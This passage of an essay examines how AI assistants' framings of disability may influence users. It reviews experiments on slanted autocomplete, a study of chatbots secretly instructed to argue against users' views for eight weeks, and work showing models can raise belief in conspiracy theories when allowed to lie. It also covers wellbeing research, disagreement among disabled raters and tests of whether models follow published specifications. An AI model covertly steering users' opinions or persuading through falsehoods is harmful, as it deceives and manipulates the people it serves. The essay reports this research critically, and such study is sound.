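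People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without any help on average, so they weren't just accepting text to finish quickly. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. Few noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent of those whose assistant agreed with them said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 per cent of those whose assistant disagreed.

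*Reactive Writers* (2026) uses 1,291 writing sessions of this kind to examine what changed in the text. The critical assistant often suggested addiction, bullying and loneliness, while the positive one suggested global connection, and participants' posts followed these suggestions to some extent. This is close to what a framing does, because all of those topics are reasonable to raise about social media. A student who uses an assistant to draft an email to a university could be influenced in the same way. If the suggested sentences describe the student's condition and apologise for the trouble, the student may never mention the university's duty to provide captions.

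Two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), found larger effects. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Suggestions that favoured testing shifted opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even though about 30 per cent of users accepted none of them. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so the information alone doesn't explain the shift.

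In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified organisms or voting rights for felons. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier, whereas people in the 2023 study had to recall their original opinions at the end, which was a weakness. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, and warning people about the slant, before or after they wrote, made no difference. This suggests that a disclaimer may not fix a slanted default. But the researchers measured only short-term effects, and the shift may have faded within days.

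### Eight weeks of covert argument

Models are also persuasive in conversation when someone instructs them to be. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a June 2026 study in which models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, but argues that there is no sign of such effects outside experiments.

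Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested why that might be. They built a chatbot platform and gave 3,160 registered American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind about the policy.

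Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero (95 per cent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), though a more sensitive three-question scale did detect a small effect.

Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations, and four in ten people in that group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. But people who did encounter the argument changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation. The covert remarks had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly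 more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test on the same platform. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced view. The table compares the effects, including the effects on opinion in the 2023 writing experiment.

| What participants did | Shift in opinion, in standard deviations |
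|---|---|
| Wrote one post with a slanted assistant | 0.19 to 0.22 |
| Discussed social media with a slanted chatbot | 0.17, and 0.10 three weeks later |
| Had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income | 0.36 |
| Used a covertly slanted chatbot for eight weeks | 0.03 |

Requiring a model to be truthful limits some kinds of persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model. When allowed to lie, the model could substantially raise belief in the theory, but it was much less effective when told to use only accurate information. The same instruction would do little to limit the influence of framings of disability, because a reply about hearing aids and a reply about captions can both be accurate.

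### From policy opinions to one's own condition

The main obstacle to covert persuasion is that a chatbot seldom gets a natural chance to bring up a topic like basic income. This hardly applies when people ask about a disability, because any answer to a student who says "I can't follow my lectures" has to describe the problem somehow. For that student, the social media test is probably a better guide than the covert test, and it suggests a modest effect that can last for weeks. A developer's default framing would probably change very little for people who never ask about disability.

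The effect on the student could be smaller than in the social media test, because the researchers told that chatbot to promote a view, while a reply that puts hearing aids first is meant only to help. People who have been disabled for a long time also know a lot about their own situation, which may be why disabled participants changed their views less in the British trial.

Someone who lost their hearing last month, or a hearing parent who has just learned that their baby is deaf, may not have firm opinions about deafness. Velez and colleagues chose basic income as their topic partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it either. These people are also asking because they intend to act on the answer. But they will hear from doctors, relatives and perhaps other deaf people, so an assistant's framing would be one influence among several.

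None of these experiments measured what people did about their own condition, and opinions are a poor guide to that. A student who has never heard of live captions might request them once an assistant mentions them, without changing their mind about what disability is. Another might become convinced that the university is at fault and still never ask for captions. So even if framings have only small effects on opinion, the order and content of a reply could have large effects on what people do.

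### A test with real requests

A direct test would need people with a real problem of their own. Researchers could recruit students and employees who have trouble hearing in lectures or meetings, including many whose hearing loss is recent. Two weeks beforehand, participants would report what they think causes their difficulties and what they have already tried. Each would then put their own question to the same model, which would have one of four instructions, chosen at random:

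- Begin with treatment and devices.
- Begin with changes to the surroundings.
- Present both without recommending either.
- No instruction about framing, to measure the model's existing default.

The first three kinds of reply should contain the same facts and options and be about the same length. Otherwise, the groups might differ only because one learned about captions and another didn't. Every reply, including those in the fourth group, should check for sudden hearing loss so that the experiment doesn't delay urgent treatment.

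The main outcome would be what people did over the next eight weeks, such as contacting their university or employer, seeing an audiologist or trying a device. Copies of emails and appointment confirmations would be more reliable than memory. The researchers should also measure how much of a lecture or meeting each person could follow, because asking for captions doesn't help if nobody provides them. They should repeat the original questions about causes and add separate ones about self-blame and hope, in case a framing improves one and worsens the other.

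The test would have to be large. Suppose that 30 per cent of people contacted their university or employer after a reply that began with devices, and 35 per cent after one that began with the surroundings. The researchers would need about 1,400 people in each of four groups, or 5,600 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Comparing people with new and long-standing hearing loss would take more people. A developer could find that many among its users far more easily than a university could, though it would need their consent and should let outside researchers analyse the results.

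## Whose judgement of the harm should count

An experiment could show that one framing sends more students to an audiologist and another sends more to the university's disability office, but someone would still have to judge which students ended up better off. Disabled people and outsiders often disagree about questions like that.

### The disability paradox

In *The disability paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger reported on interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent described their quality of life as good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this a paradox because most outside observers think these people's daily lives are undesirable.

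Doctors are among those who are pessimistic about life with a serious disability. *Surrogate Wars*, an article about disputes over end-of-life care, cites research in which 82.4 per cent of physicians thought that people with serious disabilities such as spinal cord injuries had a worse quality of life than non-disabled people. Only 18 per cent of clinicians imagined they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, while 92 per cent of people with such an injury said they were glad to be alive.

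Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed only disabled people, so their figure can't show whether non-disabled people would have answered more positively. Nearly half of the interviewees gave a less favourable answer, and *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease* notes that these people often reported pain and fatigue. Someone can also be glad to be alive and still wish they could walk. The physicians could be right that disabled people are less satisfied on average but still have greatly overestimated the difference.

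### How far people recover

Panel studies, which interview the same people every year, can show what happens to someone's satisfaction after they become disabled. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, used a British panel in which people rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 7. People without a disability averaged 5.28. People who were too disabled to work but could manage daily tasks such as housework and stairs averaged 4.69, and those who were unable to do one or more of these tasks averaged 4.05.

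The survey collected at least five consecutive years of answers from 61 people who became disabled while taking part. Their average answer was about 4.8 in the two years before they became disabled, 3.7 in the year it happened and 4.1 two years later. Oswald and Powdthavee used the whole panel to estimate how much of the drop remained for someone who had been disabled for three years.

| Disability | Initial drop | Drop remaining | Share recovered |
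|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.41 | 0.20 | About 50% |
| Severe | 0.60 | 0.41 | About 30% |

These estimates compare each person only with themselves at other times. When Oswald and Powdthavee also compared different people with each other, the recovery disappeared, and the drop for severe disability grew slightly, from 0.96 to 1.06 points. But the people who became disabled were less satisfied than average even beforehand, so comparing them with other people can make an existing gap look like an effect of disability.

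The psychologist Richard Lucas analysed the same British panel and a German one, and concluded in 2007 that people hardly adapt to disability. His method was closer to the one that compares different people, which Oswald and Powdthavee thought probably explained the disagreement.

Later studies don't fully agree either. *Onset of disability and life satisfaction* (Pagán-Rodríguez, 2011) found that disabled working-age men in the German panel did recover with time. *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability* (2023) followed 9,543 people in Britain who developed a long-standing illness or disability. Their satisfaction fell sharply and then partly recovered, while their ratings of their own health recovered less. *Testing the Buffering Effect of Social Relationships in a Prospective Study* (Lucas and Chopik, 2021) found a large fall in satisfaction in Australia,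 which was no smaller for people who had more social support beforehand. On balance, partial recovery seems likely, with large differences between people.

These studies measure what happens when a disability begins, so they provide little evidence about a student who was born deaf. Oswald and Powdthavee counted people as disabled only if they were unable to work, so part of the drop may come from losing a job.

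### Why the ratings differ

Outsiders may not know what life with a disability is like. When people imagine an unfamiliar condition, they concentrate on what would change and forget what would stay the same, which psychologists call the focusing illusion. A hearing person who imagines going deaf may think about music and phone calls and forget about dinner, friends and good books. If this is the main reason outsiders and disabled people rate life with a disability differently, disabled people's ratings are the ones to use.

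If people have really adapted to a disability, that is also a reason to rely on their own ratings of their lives, but it then matters when researchers ask. Ten years after an injury, someone may have learned new skills and found a job that suits them. Their rating may be accurate for their life now but a poor guide to the first year, when people are especially likely to need help.

A more troubling possibility is that disabled people have lowered their expectations. Someone who has been turned down for thirty jobs may stop wanting one and then report being satisfied. Their answer would hide a harm that the social model blames on society, so activists have as much reason to worry as doctors do. Outsiders' guesses wouldn't be any better, but researchers could ask about work, friendships and freedom of movement as well as satisfaction. An assistant shouldn't assume this of a user without specific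 evidence, because the explanation can be used to dismiss anything a contented disabled person says, a habit Elizabeth Barnes warned about.

Disabled people may also use the rating scale differently. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006), in *It must be awful for them*, point out that respondents must decide what the numbers mean before choosing one, and that patients and non-patients often rate the same condition very differently. A disabled person might choose 7 while thinking "bearing in mind that I am disabled". Oswald and Powdthavee reply that people with long-standing disabilities still report lower satisfaction, which seems inconsistent with a fundamental change of standard. But a partial change would also fit their results.

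Their better evidence is that people also recovered on a questionnaire about psychological distress. They also cite a study that asked kidney dialysis patients about their mood at particular moments and found little sign that they were less happy than healthy people. People have less room to apply a private standard when they are asked about their mood right now. If private standards did explain most of the gap, neither group's raw scores would be usable. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, an article about people who seem unresponsive but can follow instructions in their minds, reviews the research and concludes that such standards can't be the main explanation. *Misimagining the Unimaginable* finds that patients misreport their wellbeing and healthy people mispredict it.

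*A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the muscle-wasting disease ALS who have a feeding tube, suggests that people asked about their quality of life report the good things they can still experience, without weighing them against the bad. If so, missing lectures may still matter to a deaf student who says that life is good.

### Putting a number on a disability

Health economists attach numbers to health conditions, so they have to choose whose ratings to use. A disability weight runs from 0, for full health, to 1, for a state as bad as death. Subtracting it from 1 gives a quality weight, and multiplying the quality weight by years of life gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Health systems use QALYs to compare treatments.

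Suppose the public gives a condition a quality weight of 0.7, people who have it give it 0.9, and each patient has 20 years to live.

| | Public's rating | Disabled people's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Curing the condition | 20 × 0.3 = 6 QALYs | 20 × 0.1 = 2 QALYs |
| Saving the life of someone who will still have it | 20 × 0.7 = 14 QALYs | 20 × 0.9 = 18 QALYs |

Using disabled people's own ratings of their quality of life makes their lives count for more when a hospital decides whom to save, but it also makes a cure look less worth paying for. Someone waiting for treatment for chronic pain might prefer the health service to use the public's ratings, while someone worried about access to intensive care would prefer disabled people's ratings. The Compact essay *I Am a Wheelchair User. My Life Is Worth Living* objects that quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) devalue disabled people's lives. Some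 health economists avoid part of this problem by counting every extra year of life equally, whatever the person's health.

The public's ratings also depend on framing. The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the damage done by diseases around the world, bases its weights on how members of the public compare short descriptions of health conditions. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from about 0.03 in the 2010 edition to about 0.2 in the 2013 edition, after the researchers reworded the descriptions, although deafness itself hadn't changed. An assistant that quoted either number as the harm of being deaf would be reporting how people reacted to a description of it.

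### Disagreement among disabled people

Preferring disabled people's judgement leaves open which disabled people to ask. Sharif, McCall and Bolante (2022) surveyed 519 disabled people from 23 countries. Of these, 49 per cent preferred "disabled people", 33 per cent preferred "people with disabilities", and the rest had no preference. Preferences also vary between groups. *AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which 87 per cent of autistic American adults preferred terms like "autistic person" to "person with autism".

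Strong as that preference is, about one autistic adult in eight does not share it. An assistant that corrected "I'm a person with autism" would be correcting how some people choose to describe themselves. It can avoid this by using the term each user uses for themselves, and it needs a default only when it writes about disabled people in general.

The dispute over "profound autism" is harder because it affects research and services as well as wording. In 2021 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* proposed the term for autistic people who need an adult available around the clock, usually because they have a severe intellectual disability, very little language or both. In 2023 the CDC estimated that about 27 per cent of autistic eight-year-olds met a similar definition. Many of the term's supporters are parents who say that researchers and the public overlook children like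 theirs. Many autistic self-advocates say that the label encourages people to underestimate those who receive it and that describing the help each person needs would be more useful.

In April 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that autism "destroys families" and described children who would never hold a job, write a poem or go on a date. Many autistic adults replied that they had done all three. Some parents said Kennedy had described their child accurately, and he later said his remarks were about those with the most severe difficulties.

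Both replies can be true, because they are about different people. The disagreement over a cure has a similar cause. Some parents who say they want a cure mean that they want their child to stop having seizures or hitting their own head, and many self-advocates would support treating these. Self-advocates usually object to the aim of making someone not autistic, which they regard as replacing the person. If a user asks whether autism should be cured, an assistant could ask which of these they mean. But some parents do want their child not to be autistic, and clarifying the question won't resolve their disagreement with self-advocates.

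### How closely AI models match disabled raters

A developer might hope to train a model to recognise harm as disabled people do. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) compared AI models' judgements of ableism with disabled people's. They collected 175 ableist comments, mostly from social media, and 25 others. They asked 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and four AI models to rate how ableist the comments were, from 1 to 10.

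Disabled people rated the ableist comments 7.15 on average, and non-disabled people rated them 6.19. Among the models, Gemini's average was the lowest at 5.49 and Claude's the highest at 8.23, with Llama and GPT-4 in between. Claude and Llama also rated some comments as ableist that disabled people did not. For example, Claude gave 6.6 to a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, while disabled people gave it 1.3.

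A model's average rating can be close to disabled people's even when their ratings of individual comments differ. The researchers also collected ratings of how toxic each comment was, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Llama's average for the ableist comments was 6.91, close to disabled people's 7.07, but the correlation between their ratings was only 0.48. The largest gaps included compliments, such as "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart", for which disabled people's average was 9.67 and GPT-4's was 3.80. Another 40 disabled people reviewed the models' explanations and often found them vague, clinical or judgmental.

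The follow-up shows that judgements of a comment can depend heavily on which disabled people a developer asks. In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) asked 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India to rate 100 of the comments, this time from 0 to 10. The average ableism ratings were close, at 6.5 for the Americans and 7.0 for the Indians, but the two groups rated some individual comments very differently.

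| Comment | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| "All people with disabilities are defective" | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| "Are you sure your partner loves you?" | 8.1 | 0.7 |
| "It's amazing how positive you are!" | 1.6 | 5.3 |

Indian participants often judged a remark by the speaker's apparent intention and took encouragement as kindly meant, while Americans more often found it condescending. Four American models rated the ableist comments 8.6 on average, higher than either group of participants did, and four Indian models rated them 6.1. Telling the models to consider India made little difference to most of their scores. The American models were also generally more lenient when the same comments were in Hindi, although the Indian participants' ratings hardly changed. Only three to five people rated each comment, so the figures for single comments are rough, but the differences in the table are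 large.

### What a low agreement score means

Disabled raters also disagree within one country. Researchers often measure this with kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For AUTALIC, a dataset of 2,400 sentences about autism from Reddit, Rizvi and colleagues had three annotators label each sentence and reported a kappa of 0.25, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The annotators used the label "ableist" about 14 per cent of the time. Two people using it that often at random would agree on about 76 per cent of sentences, so a kappa of 0.25 corresponds to agreement on about 82 per cent. The annotators mostly agreed that ordinary sentences were harmless, but agreed much less about which ones were ableist. Kappa between the AI models and the human labels averaged only 0.09, though these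 were mostly small models.

Those labels can't be taken as autistic people's judgement, because the annotators were nine student volunteers, of whom at least three identified as neurodivergent, a broader term than autistic. Their training linked the medical model to the Nazi eugenics programme, and the definition of ableism they used mentions the assumption that disabled people need to be "fixed". Annotators who finished their work sooner after the training agreed with each other more. Medical language or stereotypes were common in the sentences they disagreed about most. A developer who trained a model on AUTALIC could therefore be choosing *adopt one* without realising it.

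*DisaBench* used four raters with experience of disability and had two of them judge each of 525 AI answers. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.31, and for pity it was 0.09, barely better than chance. In a related task, each rater gave the highest harm ratings to the categories closest to their own disability. The raters' experience covered mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision, so it seems that no deaf person judged the answers to deaf users. When two raters disagreed, a fifth person with expertise in testing AI systems decided. That person made nearly half of the final judgements that an answer was harmful (57 of roughly 124).

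Raters can be reliable even when they disagree. If one disabled person finds a sentence pitying and another finds it kind, both may be reporting their reactions accurately. It is a mistake to turn their answers into a single label and call it the community's view. A developer could keep the individual ratings and check whether an answer that most raters accept consistently offends members of one group.

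Disabled readers don't always prefer other disabled people's explanations. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, had 110 disabled people mark ableist wording in short stories and combined their comments into one set per story. A second group of disabled people compared these with comments by GPT-4o, believing that both came from an AI model. They agreed with both sets about equally often, but 43.9 per cent preferred GPT-4o's and 23.4 per cent preferred the human ones. Readers liked GPT-4o's consistent, accessible style, whereas the human comments were a composite of several people's writing, which GPT-4o had helped to summarise. The result is therefore better evidence about presentation than about who understands ableism better.

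### People who cannot easily speak for themselves

Lived experience gives someone strong authority about their own life, but less about the life of another person with the same diagnosis. The people who can answer a survey may also differ systematically from those who can't.

This problem arises in *Disability, discrimination and death*, which asks whether hospitals may ration life-saving treatment for disabled newborns. Children with cerebral palsy report being about as satisfied as other children, which is a good reason to distrust an outsider's gloomy prediction for a baby with the condition. But this evidence comes from children who could report their own satisfaction, so it is weaker for a baby who may never be able to.

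Professionals are an obvious alternative, but they bring the pessimism that surveys have found among doctors. *Surrogate Wars* recounts a woman's testimony to Texas legislators about a hospital committee that was considering withdrawing her mother's life support. The daughter said the physician in charge proposed to decide by asking "five simple questions", beginning with whether her mother could feed herself. Knowing this would help the committee judge how much help she needed, but not whether she valued being alive.

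Families usually know a person who doesn't talk far better than disabled adults who can speak do, but they also have interests of their own, and may be exhausted or afraid about who will provide care after they die. Disabled adults who can speak have never met the person, but they may recognise a kind of distress that a parent misses. Both have useful evidence, but neither can replace the person's own view if there is any way to get it. Someone who doesn't talk may be able to use pictures, a tablet or eye movements, and an assistant should suggest these before it helps anyone guess what the person wants. It should also warn against facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the person's hand as they type, because controlled tests have repeatedly found that the helper was producing the words.

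Suppose a mother asks an AI model how to stop her sixteen-year-old autistic son, who doesn't speak, from biting his arms until they bleed. Nobody needs to decide what autism is before agreeing that he is being harmed. His mother knows when it happens and what has calmed him before. Autistic adults who used to hurt themselves can suggest causes she may not have considered, such as unbearable noise, and a doctor can check for toothache or an ear infection. The son's own behaviour is also evidence, such as biting less in a quiet room or pushing away the headphones she offers.

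If she asks instead how to stop him flapping his hands, the harm is much less clear. The flapping may embarrass her but calm him. Autistic adults whose parents or therapists trained them to keep their hands still probably know better than she does what he would lose by stopping.

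## Choosing a rule and testing it on requests

The mother who asks how to stop her son biting himself needs a different kind of answer when she asks about his hand-flapping, and a specification has to cover both questions in advance. The table compares *adopt one*, *present several* and *defer to the user* by applying all three to the same four invented requests. It uses the social version of *adopt one*, which begins with what could change in the person's surroundings, and a version of *defer to the user* that still corrects factual errors.

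| Request | Adopt one (social) | Present several | Defer to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a benefits form that asks only what the claimant can't do | Describes barriers. The assessor may find too little about the claimant's own limits and refuse the claim. | Explains rival views of disability. The form is still blank. | Answers in the form's terms, but repeats "I manage" from someone who manages only with help. |
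| A manager asks whether an employee with epilepsy "can do the job" | Lists adjustments, but may skip a real danger, such as work on a roof. | Gives a medical and a social view. The manager can pick the more convenient one. | Accepts that the diagnosis decides the matter. |
| An expectant parent asks what a Down syndrome result means | Talks about support and inclusion, and may play down health problems. | Covers health, family life and support, but may overwhelm a frightened parent. | Echoes the parent's fear or calm, so two parents with the same result learn different things. |
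| A person with chronic pain asks why life is so hard | Blames employers and services, and misses most of the loss if the pain causes it. | Offers theories to someone in distress. | Has no framing to follow, or agrees that "my body is useless". |

A medical version of *adopt one* would suit the benefits form better, but it would encourage the manager to judge the employee by a diagnosis.

### What a good answer would need

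A claimant can't change the framing of a benefits form, and an assistant that wrote about inaccessible buses in answer to a question about walking could cost them the benefit. Unlike an AI tool that helps officials assess claims, this assistant works for the claimant, so it should describe their deficits and make sure the answers are complete. People who have lived with a condition for years often write "I can cook" when they mean that they can heat soup but can't lift a full pan. Under the rules for Britain's Personal Independence Payment, for example, a claimant counts as able to do an activity only if they can do it safely, to an acceptable standard, as often as they need to and in a reasonable time. The assistant should ask about each of these criteria and about bad days, without exaggerating anything. It could also explain that the form covers only the claimant's difficulties, because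 some people find it humiliating to describe themselves this way for twenty pages.

The assistant can't answer the manager's question until it knows more about the job and the seizures. Medication controls seizures in most people with epilepsy. A clerk who hasn't had a seizure for three years may need no changes, while a roofer who had one last month shouldn't be on a ladder. The assistant should first ask what the work involves, which none of the three rules requires. It should also suggest talking to the employee about which tasks would be risky and what would make them safe, and warn that deciding based on the diagnosis alone may be unlawful.

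The expectant parent most urgently needs to know whether the result comes from a screening test or a diagnostic one. Suppose a screening test detects 99 per cent of pregnancies with Down syndrome and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. Among 100,000 women with a prior chance of 1 in 1,000, it would flag 99 of the 100 affected pregnancies and about 100 unaffected ones, so only about half of the positive results would be correct. If the prior chance were 1 in 100, as it is for some older women, it would flag 990 affected pregnancies and 99 unaffected ones, and 91 per cent of the positive results would be correct. A diagnostic test can show whether the fetus has Down syndrome, but it carries a small risk of miscarriage. All this is true in every framing, and a parent who doesn't know it could make a permanent decision because of a false positive.

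If the diagnosis is certain, framing matters a great deal. About half of babies with Down syndrome have a heart defect, which surgeons can often repair. Most people with the condition have a mild or moderate intellectual disability, and how much they do as adults depends partly on schooling and support. Outsiders often misjudge life with a disability, so the answer should include what people with Down syndrome and their families report. The parent hasn't said whether they are thinking of ending the pregnancy, and the assistant shouldn't assume either way. *Present several* works best here, provided the assistant first gives the facts about the test and then asks what the parent wants to know.

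The person in pain may not want an explanation. "Why is my life so hard?" can be a request for sympathy or a hint of suicidal thoughts, and an assistant that answered with causes, whether medical or social, might miss both. It would do better to acknowledge the pain, ask what has been hardest lately, and ask directly about suicide if anything suggests it. The hardest thing might be sleep, money or a doctor who doesn't believe them, and each needs different help.

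### Two framings in one law

Disability law uses the medical model to decide who has rights and the social model to decide what those rights are. The United Kingdom's *Equality Act 2010* replaced the Disability Discrimination Act 1995 in England, Scotland and Wales and kept the earlier Act's mixture of the two. Section 6 still defines disability by the person's impairment, which must have a substantial and long-term effect on daily activities. Section 20 covers the person's surroundings, and requires employers, universities and others with a duty under the Act to take reasonable steps when a practice, a physical feature or the lack of an aid puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage. They generally can't make the disabled person pay for the change.

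The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) has a similar structure. Its main definition requires an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity. According to a plain-language summary of *Title 42, §12102*, which contains the definition, conditions that come and go count if they would limit someone when active. Anyone applying the test must also ignore the benefit of medicines and devices, except ordinary glasses and contact lenses. An employee whose tablets prevent seizures can therefore still qualify. OpenJurist's *42 USC 12102* lists interpreters and modified equipment among the ADA's "auxiliary aids and services". These aids change how other people communicate with the disabled person or what they provide.

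The American definition also covers people whom others merely regard as impaired, so it is not purely medical. The official text on govinfo excludes only impairments that are minor and last, or are expected to last, six months or less. An employer could therefore break the law by firing someone it wrongly believed to have epilepsy.

The ADA National Network's *How Is Disability Defined in the Americans with Disabilities Act?* explains that the Act protects a person only if they are also "qualified". In employment, this means being able to perform the essential functions of the job with or without reasonable accommodation. So under American law, the manager's question becomes "Can they do the main parts of the job, and what would have to change?" rather than "Can they do the job?"

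A law that gives people enforceable rights needs some way to decide who has them. The medical model provides one, because a court can ask for evidence of an impairment. But that evidence does little to show which step, door or rota is causing the trouble, and the social model is more useful for that. Critics rightly object that people have to prove something is wrong with them before anyone has to fix the building.

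A specification could copy the structure without the entry test, since an assistant can suggest captions to anyone. It could require the model to use medical terms when it checks for an emergency, describes a treatment or fills in a form that requires them, and to use the language of barriers when it works out what an employer or university could change. This would work well for the form and the manager's question, but not for the person in pain, who hasn't yet said which kind of help they want.

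### Five questions for the authors

The failures in the table suggest five things to consider when choosing a rule for a type of request. They are proposals, and each has difficulties.

Authors should ask whether people disagree about facts or values. The difference between a screening result and a diagnosis is factual, so the model should give one answer under any rule. Whether raising a child with Down syndrome would be good for a particular family is largely a matter of values, which favours *present several*. But many questions mix the two. Whether someone "can do the job" sounds factual, yet it depends partly on how much an employer should have to change.

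If a user has explicitly stated a framing, the model has a reason to work within it. The benefits claimant hasn't stated one, because the words come from the form. The model should use those words on the form but not assume later that the claimant thinks of themselves that way. However, a person who says "my body is useless" has stated a framing very clearly and may be the one who most needs to hear another.

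The third consideration is who would be harmed by a mistake. People can reasonably take risks with their own lives, so the case for *defer to the user* is stronger when the user would be the one harmed. But if the manager gets it wrong, the employee may lose their job. This criterion identifies whose interests the answer must include, but not how to weigh them. An employee who falls from a roof could also injure a colleague, and a pregnancy affects the parents and a possible child in ways that people weigh very differently.

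It also matters whether anyone can undo the result. OpenAI already tells its models to favour reversible approaches when they take actions, and the same idea could apply to advice. A user can rewrite an email. A claimant can usually appeal a refusal, but may go months without money. Nobody can reverse the end of a pregnancy. The harder a decision is to undo, the stronger the case for showing the user more than one view of it. Waiting can also be irreversible, because the time for a test or a legal abortion can run out, so a model shouldn't always recommend it and should give any deadline along with the options.

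Finally, authors can ask which changes the user can make. The manager controls the rota and can move someone off a ladder, so an answer about surroundings is the most useful to the manager. The claimant, however, can't redesign the form. Supporters of the social model should distrust this criterion most, because people can usually change their own behaviour sooner than their surroundings. An assistant that considered only what a user could do alone would keep recommending individual remedies and leave the barriers in place, which UPIAS objected to in 1975. Authors can reduce the problem by counting requests, complaints and joint action as changes the user can make.

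For the four requests, these considerations favour following the form's framing for the claimant, covering both adjustments and a safety check for the manager, giving the expectant parent several perspectives, and asking the person in pain a question before using any framing. An opponent could fairly object that this gives the model too much to weigh. A single rule would work worse on some requests, but it would be easier for users to predict and for outsiders to check.

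### Checking whether a model follows its rule

Even a simple rule needs testing. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow the behavioral guidelines that developers publish. The researchers divided guidelines from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements. GPT-4.1 wrote test requests for each statement, and the researchers kept 20 for each, or 2,360 in all. Sixteen models from six developers answered the requests, and other models judged whether each answer complied.

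The researchers proposed that, at a minimum, a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own document when judged by that same model. Anthropic's model did so 81.6 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 75.9 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. Google's score is hard to interpret because its document was a set of rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, and Gemini's developers may not have trained it on them. The researchers also selected requests that would produce a range of good and bad answers, so these figures don't show how often the models comply in ordinary use.

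OpenAI's document required models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and acknowledge a lack of expertise. Judges marked several answers as violations because they explained how to perform CPR, which broke the rule's wording but served its purpose, since CPR could save someone's life. A judge could make the same mistake with a disability rule such as "begin with the surroundings", by penalising an assistant that first asked a deaf student whether the hearing loss was sudden. A model trained on those judgements would learn to skip the question.

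Twenty requests are also too few to measure one clause well. If a model passes 80 per cent of them, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take nearly 700 requests.

### Finding conflicts before users do

*SpecEval* starts from what a document contains, while Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for situations in which a document's principles conflict or don't cover the case. They began with 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Models then wrote requests in which an assistant couldn't fully serve both values, including versions in which the user clearly favoured one. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and the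 main analysis covered more than 300,000 of them.

Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, using the larger of the figures for the two values. Suppose five models answered the deaf student, and their answers scored 6, 5, 3, 1 and 0 for favouring changes to the surroundings. The standard deviation would be about 2.3, well above the researchers' threshold of 1.5 for high disagreement. More than 70,000 of the requests produced wide disagreement across most of the models.

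Models from different companies follow different documents, so the more informative comparison used five OpenAI models that all follow OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether their answers complied with it. Counting answers whose compliance was unclear as failures, all five models failed in 1.1 per cent of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1 per cent of scenarios where they disagreed widely. Among the scenarios with wide disagreement, the rate rose from 0.7 per cent at the low end of disagreement to 9.7 per cent at the high end. When five models take different approaches and all violate the same document, its requirements may conflict.

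The judges also often disagreed with each other (kappa 0.42). Claude flagged 48.1 per cent of 5,000 answers, while o3 flagged 35.5 per cent. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one that contained nothing false. o3 accepted it, but Claude flagged the omissions as a breach of the rule on accuracy. The same dispute would arise over a reply that described hearing aids correctly but left out captions.

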